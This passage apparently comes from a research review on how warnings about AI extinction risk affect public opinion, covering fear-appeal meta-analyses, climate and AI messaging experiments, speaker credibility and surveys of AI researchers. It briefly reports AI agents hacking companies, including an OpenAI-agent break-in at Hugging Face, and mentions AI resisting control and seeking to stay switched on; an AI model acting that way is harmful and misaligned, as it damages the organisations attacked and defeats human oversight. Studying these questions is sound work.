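Messages that told people they could do something about the danger had roughly double the effect of those that didn't. But messages without such a statement still worked, which counts against the strictest version of the theory, which predicts that they backfire. The table compares different studies, so other differences between them could explain the gap. A few experiments compared the two kinds of message directly. In one of the larger ones (Wong and Cappella, 2009), a stronger threat made no difference to people's intentions when efficacy was low (*d* = −0.01) and a large difference when it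 was high (*d* = 0.81).

Warnings about AI extinction mostly match the rows of the table with weaker effects. They stress severity, rarely include steps a listener can take, and address the general population. Acting on them often means applying political pressure repeatedly. Their effect is therefore probably smaller than 0.29. However, the margins of error for students and the general population overlap, so the low figure of 0.14 may be partly due to chance.

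Making an already frightening message more frightening may not make it more persuasive. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 comparisons between moderate and high fear, with an average difference in effect of −0.05 (margin of error −0.34 to 0.24). This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss. It doesn't support the inverted U, in which persuasion peaks at moderate fear, but it also gives scientists little reason to replace "very dangerous" with "everyone dies" to persuade people.

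The main limitation is that about four-fifths of the samples concerned health. Only 13 concerned the environment or society, and the average effect in those was 0.24. Fewer than a third of the experiments checked whether people felt more afraid, so some messages may have worked by causing anger or disgust, or by informing people. All the studies were experiments, in which people see messages they might ignore in daily life.

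Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but this finding is about averages, and a particular message can still backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Health organisations also disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

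### Gloomy messages about climate change

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI because individuals cannot solve it alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of message or exercise on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of warming. The comparison group read a passage of literature.

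Everyone then answered questions about their climate beliefs, their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and whether they would share a fact about climate change on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page completed, the researchers paid to have a tree planted.

The gloomy text raised willingness to share by 12.1%, the largest effect of the 11 interventions. But it reduced the number of trees people earned, and it lowered support for climate policy among people who had doubted climate change or been only moderately convinced of it. Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated these initial beliefs with a statistical model instead of asking beforehand, so the policy result is less certain than the sharing result.

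Gloom may have made planting a few trees seem pointless, as Witte's theory predicts when efficacy is low. Or people may have run out of patience, since the messages that reduced tree planting took the longest to get through and the planting task came last. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people had spent, they still found some of the reductions, and they also found that five other messages increased planting.

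Policy support rose most when people wrote a letter for a child to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change. The exercise made people think about their own actions as well as the danger. It worked for nearly everyone except the firmest sceptics, but the gain in support was small, at 2.6%, and the exercise also reduced tree planting.

*Narratives of hope and concern?* (van Eck and van der Meer, 2025) tested the effect of a scientist's own fear separately from that of a frightening text. In the study, 882 Americans read a blog post about heat waves by a fictional climate scientist, Professor Wilson. In one version he was "extremely scared" and thought society would struggle to make the necessary changes. In another he was confident that people could limit the damage, and in a third he expressed no feelings. The table shows average ratings on a scale from one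 to seven.

| Wilson's tone | Emotional intensity of the post | Perceived risk of climate change | Willingness to act | Wilson's credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 4.55 | 4.86 | 4.10 | 5.01 |
| Optimistic | 3.98 | 4.80 | 3.99 | 5.02 |
| Neutral | 3.87 | 4.76 | 4.11 | 4.86 |

Only the differences in emotional intensity were statistically significant. Readers found the frightened scientist's post more intense than the neutral one (*d* ≈ 0.4), but they did not think climate change more dangerous or become more willing to act. With fewer than 310 people reading each version, the experiment would usually miss an effect of *d* = 0.1. All three versions described the same dangerous heat, so the experiment tested the effect of expressing fear in a warning, not the effect of the warning itself.

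Optimism on its own did no better, which fits poorly with Witte's theory, because only the optimistic Wilson said that action could work. Its effect depended on the rest of the post. When Wilson told a story about his children's school closing in the heat, readers found him more credible if he was hopeful than if he was neutral (5.18 versus 4.70). When he gave only statistics, readers were less willing to act if he was hopeful than if he was neutral (3.77 versus 4.24). Van Eck and van der Meer suggest that people want a scientist to be either a neutral expert or a concerned citizen and dislike a mixture. They had not predicted this pattern, so somebody should repeat the experiment before scientists rely on it.

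### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

Gebru, Bender and other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and job losses. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that argued "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If the critics are right, a warning about extinction could raise concern about that risk but weaken support for action on present harms.

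In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about AI as a catastrophic threat, another's about its present harms, and the third's about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in writing style.

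The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The evidence from a ten-point version of the question was weaker, because the increase was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 predictions in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance alone.

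Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised it by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. The second experiment offers the best evidence for the critics: people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less if they happened. The drop was 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and just missed significance after adjustment. In the larger third experiment, the same measure rose slightly, though chance could easily explain the rise.

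People thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they read. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people can discuss distant dangers without automatically becoming less alert to current ones.

These results answer only part of the criticism. A person can rate two dangers equally highly, but newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time, so discussion of extinction could crowd out other subjects there without changing anybody's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi showed that reading about one danger does not reliably make people care less about the other, which is a narrower claim than their title makes.

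The researchers also asked participants about a petition for responsible AI development and about policies to govern AI. The article's main text gives results only for the ratings of risks and benefits, so it does not show whether the extra concern about catastrophe made anyone more willing to act on it.

### Fear, hope and regulation

An Oxford master's student tested that question more directly in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. About a quarter read an article that dwelt on how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. Others read either a hopeful article that described the same danger but emphasised promising work to reduce it, or one that moved from fear to hope. A control group read none of the articles.

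The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers gave extinction risk from AI the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who gave it the lowest rating fell by about two-thirds. The article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and average support was highest among readers of the hopeful one. The differences between the three were small enough to be chance, so the study is good evidence that each article raised support but weak evidence that hope worked better than fear. People who felt more afraid also supported regulation more. The hopeful article caused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by making regulation seem more effective. Readers also found it more credible.

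A plausible explanation is that people can support a pause solely because the danger seems great enough to justify one, while supporting a regulator also requires confidence that officials can manage the technology. This applies Witte's distinction between threat and efficacy to governments.

The study has weaknesses, several of which the student pointed out. The student tested many outcomes without firm predictions. Each emotion was represented by only one article, so any other difference between the articles could explain the results. The links between fear, efficacy and policy support are also correlations, and people who already liked regulation may have been more willing to say it would work.

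Writers can also hold readers' attention in ways other than frightening them. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about identifiable victims increased it more than statistics did, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Extinction is hard to describe this way because it has no victims yet.

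### Jobs, children or extinction?

The Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risk, tested messages about different dangers against each other. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each completed 15 rounds. In each round, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

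Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last. Extinction ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because it stops people from giving everything a high score. Each respondent also saw each message about three times on average. But the method measures only relative appeal, so it can't show whether any of the 18 messages would persuade people or lead them to act. The study had no control group that saw no messages, and it didn't measure what respondents did afterwards. A low rank for extinction is therefore compatible with the Oxford result, where an article about catastrophic risk increased support for regulation compared with no article.

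Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to discuss a theme. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message, in which a user said that AI had been a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, people would have chosen mental health messages as the best and the worst about equally often. A better-written message about extinction might also have done better.

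Trippenbach and colleagues had an interest in the result. They had already concluded from a survey in June that campaigners should talk about work and relationships, and they presented the message test as confirmation. They had no reason to want extinction to be an unpopular subject, since they take it seriously and want rules that would reduce the risk. But they chose the messages, and people who expect a theme to lose may unintentionally write weaker messages for it, even if they keep the lengths equal, as this team did. An independent group should repeat the test with messages written by supporters of each theme.

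Their explanation is less well supported than the result. Drawing on terror management theory, they argue that people avoid thinking about death and so reject messages about extinction. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the theory's predictions and found no support for them, even though 89 of their samples involved messages that mentioned death. The success of the messages about children also counts against the explanation, because participants in Seismic's focus groups repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. People do engage with death when they can picture it happening to someone they know. Trippenbach and colleagues also make this point, and acknowledge that nobody has tested the psychological theories directly on AI.

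The focus groups also give a reason to doubt the winning theme. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw losing one as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A warning about jobs may therefore worry people but lead them to retrain rather than support political action. Even if it leads to new laws, they may not reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules with a popular purpose, such as safety tests to protect children from chatbots, would also help against larger dangers, but they admit that politicians might stop at age limits.

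### The comparison with nuclear war

The 2023 extinction statement conveyed the seriousness of AI risk by comparing it to better-known dangers, pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans to explain their views of the statement and sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed. The largest group, who said that other priorities mattered more, often objected to the comparison. One wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad". Another called it unfair to put AI on the same scale as large world crises.

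The ambiguity of "alongside" is part of the problem. Some readers took it to mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, while others may have thought it meant only that AI belongs somewhere on the list. Someone could reject the first claim and still want strict rules for AI, so the comparison may have reduced agreement with the statement without reducing support for AI policy.

The other objections match the steps in Witte's theory fairly well. About 23% of those who disagreed did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and about 22% said it was not a threat yet. For them the threat was too remote to matter. Some seemed to think that a danger from future systems obviously needs no attention now, so a scientist who wants action has to explain why preparation takes years. Another 9% or so thought people would stay in control of AI, and one asked why nobody could just switch off a dangerous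 computer. An explanation might answer that question, but more frightening language would not.

Younger people were also more likely to mention other priorities (about 43% of the younger half, compared with 28% of the older half). Rethink Priorities had not predicted this gap and recommended checking it in a larger sample. The gap may reflect younger people's concern about climate change.

People may have disliked the statement first and come up with a reason only when asked, so the reasons they gave may not explain why they disagreed. The only way to tell whether the comparison reduced agreement is to show the statement to some people with the comparison and to others without it, which Rethink Priorities suggested as a next step.

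### Why concern does not always become action

A warning can change how dangerous people think AI is, which policies they support and what they are willing to do, but it may change one without changing the others. A person who comes to fear AI may still oppose a new agency because they distrust government or expect other countries to keep developing AI. In the Oxford study, Republicans saw more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it.

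Acting also takes time or money. This may be why the gloomy climate text increased sharing, which takes a second, but not work on the tedious task that paid for trees. In politics, one person's letter is also unlikely to decide anything, so even someone who is frightened and supports regulation can reasonably leave the writing to others.

A simple calculation shows how quickly an effect can shrink. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, cites a correlation of 0.64 between people's attitudes and their intentions. Suppose that a warning shifts attitudes by a *d* of 0.30 and affects intentions only through attitudes. If the correlation reflects cause and effect, the shift in intentions is

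0.64 × 0.30 ≈ 0.19.

If intentions and behaviour correlate at 0.5, the shift in behaviour is only about 0.10 standard deviations. Researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, far more than most of these experiments had.

Tannenbaum and colleagues did find that health messages stressing both severity and personal risk affected behaviour at least as much as attitudes. But the behaviour was often one that benefits the person doing it, such as getting a check-up. In the only study in the vaccination review that measured behaviour, adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

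Scientists should therefore look at evidence on the specific outcome they want. Fear seems to raise concern about AI and may help win support for a pause. Explaining how regulation would work probably matters as much as fear in winning support for it. Nobody has yet shown that frightening statements about AI make people more likely to change their vote or call a politician.

### What a single reading cannot show

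The AI experiments measured reactions to a few minutes of reading, while real audiences have heard warnings for years, from speakers they trust to different degrees. Researchers are also unsure how much one session can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment that had some participants read a packet of articles about severe AI risks solely to check whether a single session can shift views.

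Earlier exposure complicates the results too. When Hoes and Gilardi ran their first experiment in February 2024, the extinction statement was eight months old, and many participants, including those in the control group, had presumably come across the idea. The experiment therefore measured the added effect of five more headlines. A small added effect could mean either that warnings do little or that earlier ones had already produced most of the effect.

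Some evidence suggests that warnings have less effect on people who know the subject. At the Harvard talk on extinction risk, Kestin and Soares found that attendees already familiar with the argument changed their estimates less than newcomers did (a correlation of −0.38). Those who knew the argument may have been harder to persuade, or their initial estimates may have been so high that they had little room to rise.

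Repetition could also strengthen a warning. People tend to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, and a subject in the news every week starts to seem important. But people may also get used to the warnings, stop reading them or treat them as false alarms. Outside an experiment, they will also hear rebuttals, which most of these experiments left out, and they can skip the article.

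Some effects of single messages last longer than a day. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.35 across 14 samples in which researchers waited more than two weeks after a health message that mentioned death to measure the outcome. That is encouraging for people who warn about AI, but two weeks is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law.

Researchers could run a longer experiment by sending several thousand volunteers a weekly news summary for six months. Some versions would include warnings about AI, some would include warnings and a specific request, and the rest would include neither. Researchers could then count how many people signed a petition or contacted a representative, and follow up with them a few months after the summaries stopped.

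## Whom does the public believe about AI when experts disagree?

Americans rate AI scientists less favourably than scientists in general, and the gap is wider for trustworthiness than for competence. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared national surveys in which American adults rated AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general on 13 items. The table shows four of these items, with higher scores being more favourable. The last row shows how far liberals' overall ratings exceeded conservatives'.

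| Rating (1 to 5) | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Liberal–conservative gap | 0.28 | 0.85 | 1.32 |

Survey respondents rated AI scientists worst on unintended consequences, which are what Hinton and Bengio warn about. Many people may therefore be ready to believe a scientist who says that AI could get out of control, even if they think poorly of the profession. Ideology explained only 2% of the variation in opinions of AI scientists, compared with 17% for scientists in general and 31% for climate scientists. But the latest of these surveys dates from February 2025, 19 months before the warnings of September 2026. The term "AI scientists" also covers both a retired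 professor and a company's chief scientist, and people may trust one much more than the other.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot.

Doubts about scientists usually include doubts about their character. Bhatti and Wald (2026), in *There is not one public*, sorted 927 Americans into five groups by how credible they found scientists. All five groups rated scientists higher on competence than on integrity or goodwill. As in the Dr Wilson experiments, people who thought scientists had good motives tended to find them more credible, though this survey was about extreme heat and a food-borne disease. Someone could likewise think Dario Amodei knows more about AI than almost anybody and still question his motives for warning about it.

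### How a motive weakens a warning

Suppose that a listener puts the chance of a serious danger at 10% and then hears a warning. The speaker is someone who would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a new estimate of

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

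Now suppose that the speaker benefits from public alarm, and so would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real but 60% of the time if it were not. The same warning now moves the listener only to

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.08 / 0.62 ≈ 13%.

Both speakers are equally likely to warn of a real danger. The second speaker's warning is less informative because they would probably have given it even if there were no danger. A warning from someone who always warns should leave the listener's estimate at 10%.

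The calculation is the same even if the second speaker is sincere, since a researcher who has spent twenty years on one danger may see signs of it everywhere. The listener also has to guess both percentages, and people who already dislike AI companies will probably guess differently from people who admire them.

### Hype and regulatory capture

Critics say AI companies have two motives to exaggerate the dangers of AI. One is hype, because a company that says its product could end the world also implies that it is extremely powerful, which may attract investors. The other is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit, for example by supporting licences that small competitors cannot afford. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that David Sacks, a venture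 capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accuses companies like Anthropic of both.

Charges of self-interest are plausible for a chief executive but don't fit some other speakers well. Hinton has no AI company to promote. Bengio runs a nonprofit, though he has an interest too, since governments have promised to fund his work on the problem he warns about. Warnings can also hurt a company by encouraging politicians to regulate it and customers to avoid it. If Anthropic only wanted to advertise how powerful its models were, it could talk about curing diseases instead.

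A company could want rules that favour it and still be right that AI is dangerous and needs rules. Sacks's argument is therefore a good reason to examine the rules executives ask for, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. A requirement that independent evaluators test every powerful model, for example, is harder to explain as self-interest than a licence that only three companies could obtain.

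People who play down the danger also have motives. Jensen Huang, who dismissed Hinton's percentage as unscientific, sells the chips that AI companies need, so anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his job should discount Huang's reassurances too. Suppose an executive would call AI safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 70% of the time if it were dangerous. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance that AI was dangerous should lower that estimate only to about 8% after hearing the executive call it safe. If an expert with no stake in the matter would call it safe 80% of the time if it were safe and 20% of the time if it were dangerous, the same reassurance should lower the estimate to about 3%.

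### What a resignation shows

A costly signal is a statement that people find more believable because the speaker gave something up to make it. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and shares he would soon have owned, when he issued his warning. He also wrote "This is not a marketing stunt", which anyone could write. His resignation is better evidence of that, because few people would give up so much to promote a company they were leaving.

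Coxon's post was viewed more than 70 million times within a day. Ramkumar told PBS News Hour that one reason it got so much more attention than earlier warnings was that Coxon no longer had "skin in the game", meaning a personal stake. He also mentioned the severity of the claims and a series of incidents in which AI systems had hacked companies, so the resignation may not fully explain the attention. Coxon did still have a stake, because he held shares in OpenAI, but a slowdown in AI development would probably reduce their value, which makes his warning more believable.

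A costly signal shows that the speaker is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Listeners also hear about the one researcher who resigns and not about all those who stay. Suppose that a company employs 2,000 researchers, that its technology is safe, and that each researcher nevertheless has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming convinced that it is deadly and resigning in public. The chance that at least one of them does so is

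1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%.

A single resignation from a large company is therefore weak evidence of danger, even if the person who resigns gives up a lot. Listeners can learn more from how colleagues react. Ramkumar pointed out that others at Anthropic could have distanced themselves from Coxon. Instead, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him.

How much his agreement adds depends on whether he reached his view independently. Suppose two speakers, like the first one above, are each four times as likely to warn when a danger is real as when it isn't. If they judge independently, their two warnings should raise a listener's belief that the danger is real from 10% to 64%. If the second only repeats what the first believes, the listener should stay at 31%, the level after the first warning. Researchers at Anthropic are probably somewhere in between. They have seen the technology up close, but they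 talk to each other every day, and many were already worried about catastrophe when they chose to work there. Coxon himself had joined because of the company's reputation for safety.

### The speaker or the evidence?

Some audiences are persuaded more by an event than by anyone's opinion. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script about AI risk. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about the break-in, and many were horrified. The catastrophic risks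 that had sounded like guesswork in July now seemed plausible to them.

The Engagious focus groups are a useful source of ideas but a weak test of them. Engagious reports impressions instead of figures and did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds. The August version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Either change could have made listeners more receptive. The focus groups also compared an incident with three rich executives, so they can't show whether conservatives would have believed a scientist like Hinton.

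Conservatives' doubts about the executives may not have mattered much for policy. Even in the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures, such as requiring a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They didn't accept every criticism of AI or reject every favourable claim, but many also found the industry's promises about health, food and the economy hard to believe.

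An incident may also seem to prove more than it does. The break-in showed that AI agents can hack a company, which is far from showing that they could take control from humanity. A listener who infers the second from the first has been persuaded by a vivid story.

The best experiment that varied both the speaker and the message was on a different subject, AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans one of four short texts or none. Two texts said AI saves energy and two said it uses an enormous amount. One of each pair came from a scientist and the other from a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows how far each text moved the ratings from the average of 8.5 among people who read no text.

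| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the content of the texts had a large effect on people's responses, much larger than the identity of the speaker. The speaker had a clear effect on only one of the many outcomes measured, a preference for refrigerators with AI. The negative texts also raised support for regulating AI companies by about 5 points on a similar scale and lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity as a whole by about 10.

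These results don't show that people ignore the source of a warning about extinction. The journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions rested on scientific authority. Neither speaker had an obvious reason to mislead, so the experiment didn't test the effect of motive. The speaker should also matter more when listeners can't assess the claim themselves. People can picture a data centre's electricity bill without much help, but they have to rely on someone else's judgement about superintelligence.

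### What surveys of AI researchers find

A listener who can't choose between Hinton and LeCun could ask what most AI researchers think. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 of them. Respondents were randomly assigned one of three versions of a question about extinction or a similar loss of human power. The often-quoted median extinction risk of 5% comes from the first version.

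| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the second row should not be higher than the first. With samples this large, chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The inconsistency is a good reason to distrust the exact numbers, but it doesn't show that researchers see no danger, since at least 41% of respondents in every version put the risk at 10% or higher.

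About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. More than half also thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research, so some researchers evidently take the risk seriously but think the public is worried for the wrong reasons.

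Critics objected to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them because he thought many assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts, which organised the survey, had received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

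Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers these objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. The median was also 5% among researchers who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines. This is strong evidence that a few worried activists did not produce the result. It doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, because a leading question can influence people who have never thought about the subject more than those who have.

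The format of an answer can matter even more than the wording of the question. Grace describes a study by Karger and colleagues in which one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, before estimating the probability of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant one in a million would more likely have typed 0% than 5%. That seems right, but the result suggests many people have no stable number in mind.

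At Harvard, Kestin and Soares adapted the first question from the 2023 survey and got a median of 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Most of the difference probably comes from the self-selected audience at the talk, but Kestin and Soares also changed the question. They asked people to assume that companies would proceed "largely unimpeded" and offered seven ranges, five of which were above 20%. An unsure respondent might reasonably pick a range near the middle.

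A third approach is to let researchers say in their own words what worries them. In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers into about 50 categories (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Hype came up in 5% of answers, more often from researchers at companies than from those at universities. Overall, 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public.

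O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% as a corrective to a debate that a few powerful voices dominate, but the figure partly reflects how they asked the question and sorted the answers. People could name only one worry, and the researchers divided the answers into 50 categories, so every category looks small. Even the largest got only 11%. Another 4% worried most about alignment and control, problems that Hinton and Christiano think could lead to extinction. Together, the two categories were about as common as worries about jobs. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason.

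The 5% and the 3% are compatible because Grace's survey measured how likely researchers thought a catastrophe was, while the later one measured what came to mind first. Similarly, a driver may think there is a small chance of dying in a crash and still name the price of petrol as their main worry about driving. A journalist could truthfully report either "AI experts see a 5% chance of extinction" or "97% of AI experts worry more about something else", but the two would give readers opposite impressions.

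About 15% of the people invited to take Grace's survey responded, and the later survey got 4,260 usable answers from 99,516 invitations, or about 4%. Both surveys predate the incidents and mathematical results of 2026, so neither can show what researchers think now.

A smaller survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), gives some idea of why researchers disagree. It found two broad outlooks. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people could control and switch off, while others expected it to become an agent that resists control. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that such risks were generally overstated. Because these figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements, which makes LeCun and Hinton a poor guide to the field.

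The least concerned experts also knew the least about safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gaining power would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Field takes this as a reason to teach the basic concepts more widely. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so lack of concern may cause the lack of knowledge rather than the reverse. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and no more than about ten respondents were safety researchers, too few to compare reliably with everyone else.

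### When one expert contradicts another

Most news reports mention two or three experts and no surveys. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how readers react when one scientist makes a claim and another calls it debatable. The participants were 105 students in one experiment, 110 people from 22 countries in another and 105 Australians in another. Everyone read 16 short articles on uncontroversial subjects, such as how high birds fly on moonlit nights. In half the articles, the critic was an expert on the subject, and in half the critic had a personal or financial interest in disagreeing.

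All three groups trusted the original scientist less when the critic was a real expert. Among the Australians, trust fell from 7.05 to 6.55 out of 10 (*d* = 0.27), and belief in the claim fell by about as much. The Australians trusted a critic with a conflict of interest about a point less than one without (3.96 versus 4.95), but the criticism lowered their trust in the original scientist just as much. Only the students took the conflict into account when they judged the scientist and the claim.

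People thought less of the biased speaker but didn't give less weight to what the speaker said. If they treat AI the same way, accusing Amodei of hype may damage his reputation without making his warnings much less effective. Likewise, a reader may have distrusted LeCun because he worked for Meta and still lost some confidence in Hinton. LeCun should also do more damage than Huang, because he is an AI researcher and Huang runs a chip company.

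All of this is a guess based on small experiments about subjects few readers care about. Van Antwerpen and colleagues did not test a version without a critic, so they can't say how much disagreement itself reduces trust. Their critics also gave no reasons, unlike LeCun, who gives several.

In the opposite case, people are told that nearly all experts agree. Psychologists have studied this mostly through the claim that 97% of climate scientists believe people are causing climate change. They expect people to learn that scientists agree, then become more convinced and more worried themselves, and finally support action, as *The gateway (mis)belief model* describes.

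In studies of climate change and vaccination, telling people how far scientists agree changed their estimates of that agreement more than their own views. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, told participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Across 10,527 people, the message substantially corrected estimates of scientific agreement (*d* = 0.47), but it changed people's own beliefs only slightly (0.06 to 0.10) and their worry hardly at all (0.05). It had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis made no further difference. On vaccination, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that consensus messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 10 percentage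 points, with no sign that this increased support for vaccines.

The climate message corrected misperceptions most among people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned right, because they had underestimated the scientists' agreement most. This is encouraging for scientists, since distrust evidently did not stop these people from accepting a simple fact about what scientists think.

AI researchers have no equivalent of the 97% consensus among climate scientists, and a report of low agreement can influence people as much as a report of high agreement. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which people initially thought that about 79% of scientists agreed on climate change. Their estimate rose to 92% after a message that reported high agreement and fell to 67% after one that reported low agreement. People seem to believe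 whatever percentage they read. Campaigners on both sides of the AI debate can therefore choose a true figure that suits them, such as the 77% who think researchers should be concerned or the 43% who think the risks are overstated.

Expert disagreement probably reassures people more than it should. Suppose one expert puts the risk of extinction at 10%, a sceptic puts it at 0.01%, and a listener has no idea who is right. Giving each equal weight produces an estimate of about 5%, which is half the first expert's figure and 500 times the sceptic's. Without a convincing argument, the sceptic can halve the listener's estimate but can't bring it close to zero. The estimate also depends heavily on which experts the listener includes. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99%, and adding him to the other two would raise the average to about 36%. Journalists therefore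 affect this average, without meaning to, when they choose which experts to include in a story.

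## Did the warnings change public opinion about AI?

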